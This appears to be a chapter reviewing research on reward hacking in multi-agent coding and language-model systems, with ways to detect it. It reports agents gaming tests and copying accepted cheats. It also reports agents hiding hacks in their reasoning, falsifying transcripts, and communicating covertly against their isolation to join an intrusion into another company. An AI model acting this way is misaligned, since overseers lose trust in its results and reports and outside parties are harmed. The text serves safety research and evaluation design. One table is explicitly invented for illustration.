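Coding agents are usually tested with automatic checks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes two ways a wrong program can pass them. The checks may cover too little, or the agent may exploit a leak, for example by finding the official solution online. Training can teach an agent to rely on gaps in the checks, because passing by luck earns the same reward as solving the task.

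Language models that judge results have similar weaknesses. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its answers. This overwhelmed the judge, which passed wrong answers until the researchers added a style check.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, with a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close, although 15% to 28% of newly credited points were still wrong.

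One agent in a team can be trained to check another's work. *V1* (2026) trains a generator, which writes programs, together with a verifier, which scores them. If the verifier earns rewards for spotting wrong programs, the generator can collapse into writing empty programs that are easy to spot as wrong. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a tester rewarded whenever correct programs pass will learn to write trivial tests. The paper therefore bases the tester's reward on a separate set of tests known to be right.

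A badly designed check can punish agents for following the rules. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that check each other's work over ten episodes. Each may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log, but the log is too long to send. Both agents must therefore reject everything, and they are marked wrong because the work was correct. This gives them an incentive to approve each other's work without reading the log.

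### How one agent's hack reaches another

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that has learned to hack can pass the habit on to other agents. They first trained *source* agents to write code, rewarding them for passing a leaky evaluator that a program could interfere with. They then had these agents work with *target* agents without this training. A strict evaluator, which did not affect the reward, ran the same programs separately. They counted a program as a hack only if it passed the leaky evaluator, failed the strict one and contained one of three known kinds of interference.

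One source agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly interfered with how the evaluator reported results. The table shows how often six target agents produced hacks after interacting with this source or seeing its work. In the first column, the target saw ten of the source's passing programs for other tasks. In the second, the two agents shared a memory of past programs and results. In the third, the source wrote plans for the target to carry out.

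| Target | Saw ten programs: hacked programs | Shared memory: hacked programs | Followed plans: problems with any hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | not tested |

The third column allows several attempts per problem, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, Llama never copied a hack from code but often carried one out when a plan called for it. GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 24.9% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could revise its program, although it looks safe in this table. A team that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another.

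The researchers also built chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's programs and only the first had met the source. Suppose a small fraction *x* of the programs in circulation are hacks. An agent that sees *k* programs has a chance of about *kx* of seeing a hack. If it then produces one with probability θ, about *kx*θ of its attempts are hacks. Let *u* be the fraction of attempts that pass without a hack. The share of hacks among passing programs then changes from *x* to about (*k*θ / *u*)*x*, so what matters is the

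propagation factor = *k*θ / *u*

Hacks spread when *k*θ/*u* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, it is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where *u* is 0.8, and 2.5 on hard tasks, where *u* is 0.2. Hacks spread on the hard tasks because there are few honest solutions to dilute them.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimated factor was 3.4 when the hacked programs contained comments justifying the hack and below 1 when they didn't. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain, although nobody had asked for them. Adding honest solutions until they made up about 53% of the candidates was enough to make the hacks die out.

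Hacking also misled agents that didn't hack. Orchestrators had to assign each task to one of four coders, based on the coders' past programs and pass rates. Several chose the hacking coder more often than they chose a clean version of the same model, which would also expose other agents to more hacked code. In another test, an agent combined four coders' programs into a final answer. Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in up to 42.7% of cases when no clean coder had passed the leaky evaluator, but hacks almost disappeared when at least one had.

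Asking coders to check whether their own programs really solved the problem reduced hacking in every model tested, though most models still produced some hacks. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks, but most reviewers accepted more of them when told that the program had passed all its tests. Hiding that result from the reviewer would be safer. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

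Review multiplies the propagation factor by the ratio of the reviewer's acceptance rate for hacks to its acceptance rate for other passing programs. If the factor is 3.4 without review, the reviewer has to accept hacks less than 29% as often as other passing programs to bring the factor below 1 and stop the spread.

### Copying an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and analyses fixed in advance. They included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct programs always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

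Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison isn't randomized, because agents could see a cheat only if a teammate had already cheated, which may have been more likely on some problems.

When Vaid planted cheats in the record, the effect was smaller but still large. The share of agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one. The high 44% baseline seems to come from a sentence in the agents' instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that saw no cheats, 30 of 68 cheated with this sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

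Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. An accepted cheat gives an agent both permission and a working method, and a rejection removes only the permission. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record may therefore work better, but Vaid didn't test this.

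Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code. One planted cheater was enough for 11% of agents to cheat in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

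The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5. A designer therefore has to test the actual team rather than rely on a model's reputation.

### What training caused and what agents picked up

Vaid's agents had fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they weren't learning from rewards. Cheating spread *in context*, through the text they read. In Hu and colleagues' work, training produced the hacking in the source agents, and the target agents then picked it up in context.

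Reward wasn't the whole cause, even in the source agents. Before the reward training, the researchers had trained these agents on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the evaluator's weaknesses and called exploiting them misaligned. Agents with only the reward training or only the documents passed on almost no hacks.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reward training can cause hacking. They trained single language-model agents on small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In one game, a boat earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. Before training, the models scored badly on both measures. After training, the larger ones earned about 22 points by moving back and forth over a single arrow, while their hidden score ended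 near zero. Finer credit assignment didn't help in two other games, because the agents never tried the intended strategy, so there were no good steps to credit.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models from the same family. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly with reinforcement learning, exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6%. This comparison is weaker evidence because all of the training after the initial stage differed between the two models.

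None of these experiments trained a team together on a shared reward. Such a reward would probably strengthen both routes. If Robot A reports the radiator and all three robots are rewarded, training makes A more likely to report radiators and its teammates more likely to go to them.

A designer can check whether hacking comes from training or from context by giving the trained agents an empty record and giving untrained agents the trained team's record. Training is the likely source if the trained agents still hack, and context is if the untrained agents start to. In Vaid's study, agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't, so most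 of the effect disappeared without the conversation.

### Real incidents

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, discusses three cases. The largest occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages through a shared system. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer on tasks they couldn't solve.

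OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't perform.

The agents divided the work. Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for login details and others coordinated, and a few risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Designers often want this kind of internal structure, but here the agents used it for a hack. A measure of coordination alone would have rated the group highly.

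Both training and context seem to have contributed. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes the communication began when agents generalized from being trained to work in teams. Agents also adopted each other's goals in context. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that recognized the intrusion was out of scope but continued, partly because of "peers doing it". After engineers unknowingly wiped the first message board, agents built another within days, so clearing a shared record may not be enough.

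Anderson cautions that it is still unclear how strong the spread is. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. OpenAI had also disabled some safeguards for the test.

In the second case, copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between separate test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. In the third, human attackers split a hacking campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for different Claude agents. The third case shows how checking each agent separately can miss what the group is doing, although it wasn't reward hacking.

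Anderson also warns that rewarding agents for their contributions could lead them to exaggerate what they did, or to hide it so that others can't take the credit. This seems more likely when a judge estimates the contributions than when the designer calculates a difference reward from a known formula.

### Hold out a measure of success

The most important check is a measure of success that is not part of any reward. A human rescuer could confirm whether the search robots really found the person. The figures in this table are invented. The robots earn 1 when the heat detector goes off and 0.05 for every message.

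| Training round | Detector reward | Message bonus | Total reward | Rescuer confirms the find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 40% |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 25% |

Between rounds 100 and 300, the total reward more than doubles while confirmed success falls by almost half. At round 300, the detector goes off in 60% of searches but the rescuer confirms success in only 25% of searches, so at least 35% end in a false alarm. A designer who looked only at the total reward would keep the team from round 300, even though the team from round 100 has almost twice as many confirmed successes.

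The held-out measure can miss a hack if it has the same flaw as the training test. The same radiator would fool a second heat detector. It can also miss agents that get the right answer in a forbidden way, such as reading a file meant for the grader. Thaman therefore scores correctness and rule-breaking separately. Agents can also score well by accident. One of Çağatan and Zhao's models did well on a hidden test of whether it would avoid being shut down, but only because it treated the off-switch as an object to collect.

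The measure also stops being independent if designers keep using it to choose between training runs, because they are then optimizing for it. They would need a different measure for the final check.

### Separate the reward terms, then remove them

Tracking each reward term separately shows which terms raise the total. In the invented table, the total rises by 0.80 between rounds 100 and 300, and 0.70 of that comes from the message bonus. A bonus that keeps growing while the task reward barely changes is a typical sign of reward hacking. Spurious parallelism in teams rewarded for creating subagents is one example.

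This check can't detect a hack of the task reward itself. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace six digits using a rule, but the training test checked only the last replacement. Fully correct answers and answers with only the last replacement right earned the same reward, so the reward record didn't show which answers were fully correct.

The next step is to remove one reward term at a time and retrain. If the robots find just as many people without the message bonus, they don't need it, and if they find more, the bonus was hurting the search. Suppose that without it the detector still goes off in 60% of searches and the rescuer confirms a person in 45% of searches. Removing the bonus has helped, but at least 15% of searches still end in a false alarm, so the detector needs fixing too.

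Removing reward terms one at a time can miss hacks that occur only when two terms are present, or that either of two terms can cause alone. Differences between training runs can also hide the effect of removing a term. With three auxiliary rewards and five runs per version, a designer needs 20 runs to compare the full reward with each single removal, and 40 to test every combination.

A designer can't remove the task reward but can repair its test and retrain. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) fixed weaknesses as they appeared during training, which reduced reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of held-out problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%, so hacking had apparently been taking the place of real learning.

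### Replace partners

Replacing one agent in a trained team can expose a score that depends on a private arrangement. For example, if two agents always approve each other's work, their score should fall when an independent reviewer replaces one of them. The drop alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because teams that do the task properly also develop conventions that a new partner doesn't know.

A newcomer may also copy the hack, which keeps the score high and makes the team look adaptable. Evaluators should therefore track held-out success and the newcomer's behaviour. They should also let the newcomer work for several rounds with feedback, because some agents, like GPT-5.5, copy hacks mainly after a failed attempt. Placing a trained agent in a clean team can also show whether it brings the hack with it.

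### Inspect the highest-scoring episodes

A team's highest-scoring episodes are a good place to look for reward hacking. They may be suspiciously short, repeat the same odd move, or reach an answer without the work it should require. Video of the team's behavior can quickly confirm a hack. Short episodes can also have causes other than hacking. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* found that runs with a lazy agent had fewer turns than others.

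Reading an agent's explanation isn't enough to detect reward hacking. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, but many of these rationales presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In Hu and colleagues' study, two of the trained models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks in their written reasoning, and the other two hid or disguised nearly all of theirs. Records of agents' actions can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, so the most important records should be kept where agents can't change them.

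This check also misses hacks that earn only average rewards, so the designer should read a random sample too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants known exploits in games for one or several agents and automatically detects when agents use them. This measures how readily agents take an exploit they come across, but can't reveal exploits nobody has thought of.

### Test larger teams

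A larger team is more likely to contain an agent that discovers a hack. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding one independently, the chance that at least one does is 4% in a team of four and 92% in a team of 256. If agents share their work, the whole team may be able to use one agent's discovery. A hacking rate per agent that rises with team size or from round to round suggests that hacks are spreading between agents, since independent discovery alone would leave the rate unchanged.

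In Vaid's experiments, team size alone had little effect on cheating. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. But seeing six teammates fail honestly raised the rate to 14%. Tests of larger teams should therefore include the shared record the team will use and some tasks that are too hard for the team.

A larger team can also do worse for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as robots blocking each other, so a lower score needs further investigation. A short test can miss behavior that spreads slowly. The OpenAI agents took about three days to go from their first message on the rebuilt board to a large intrusion, so a trial of a few hours would have missed it.
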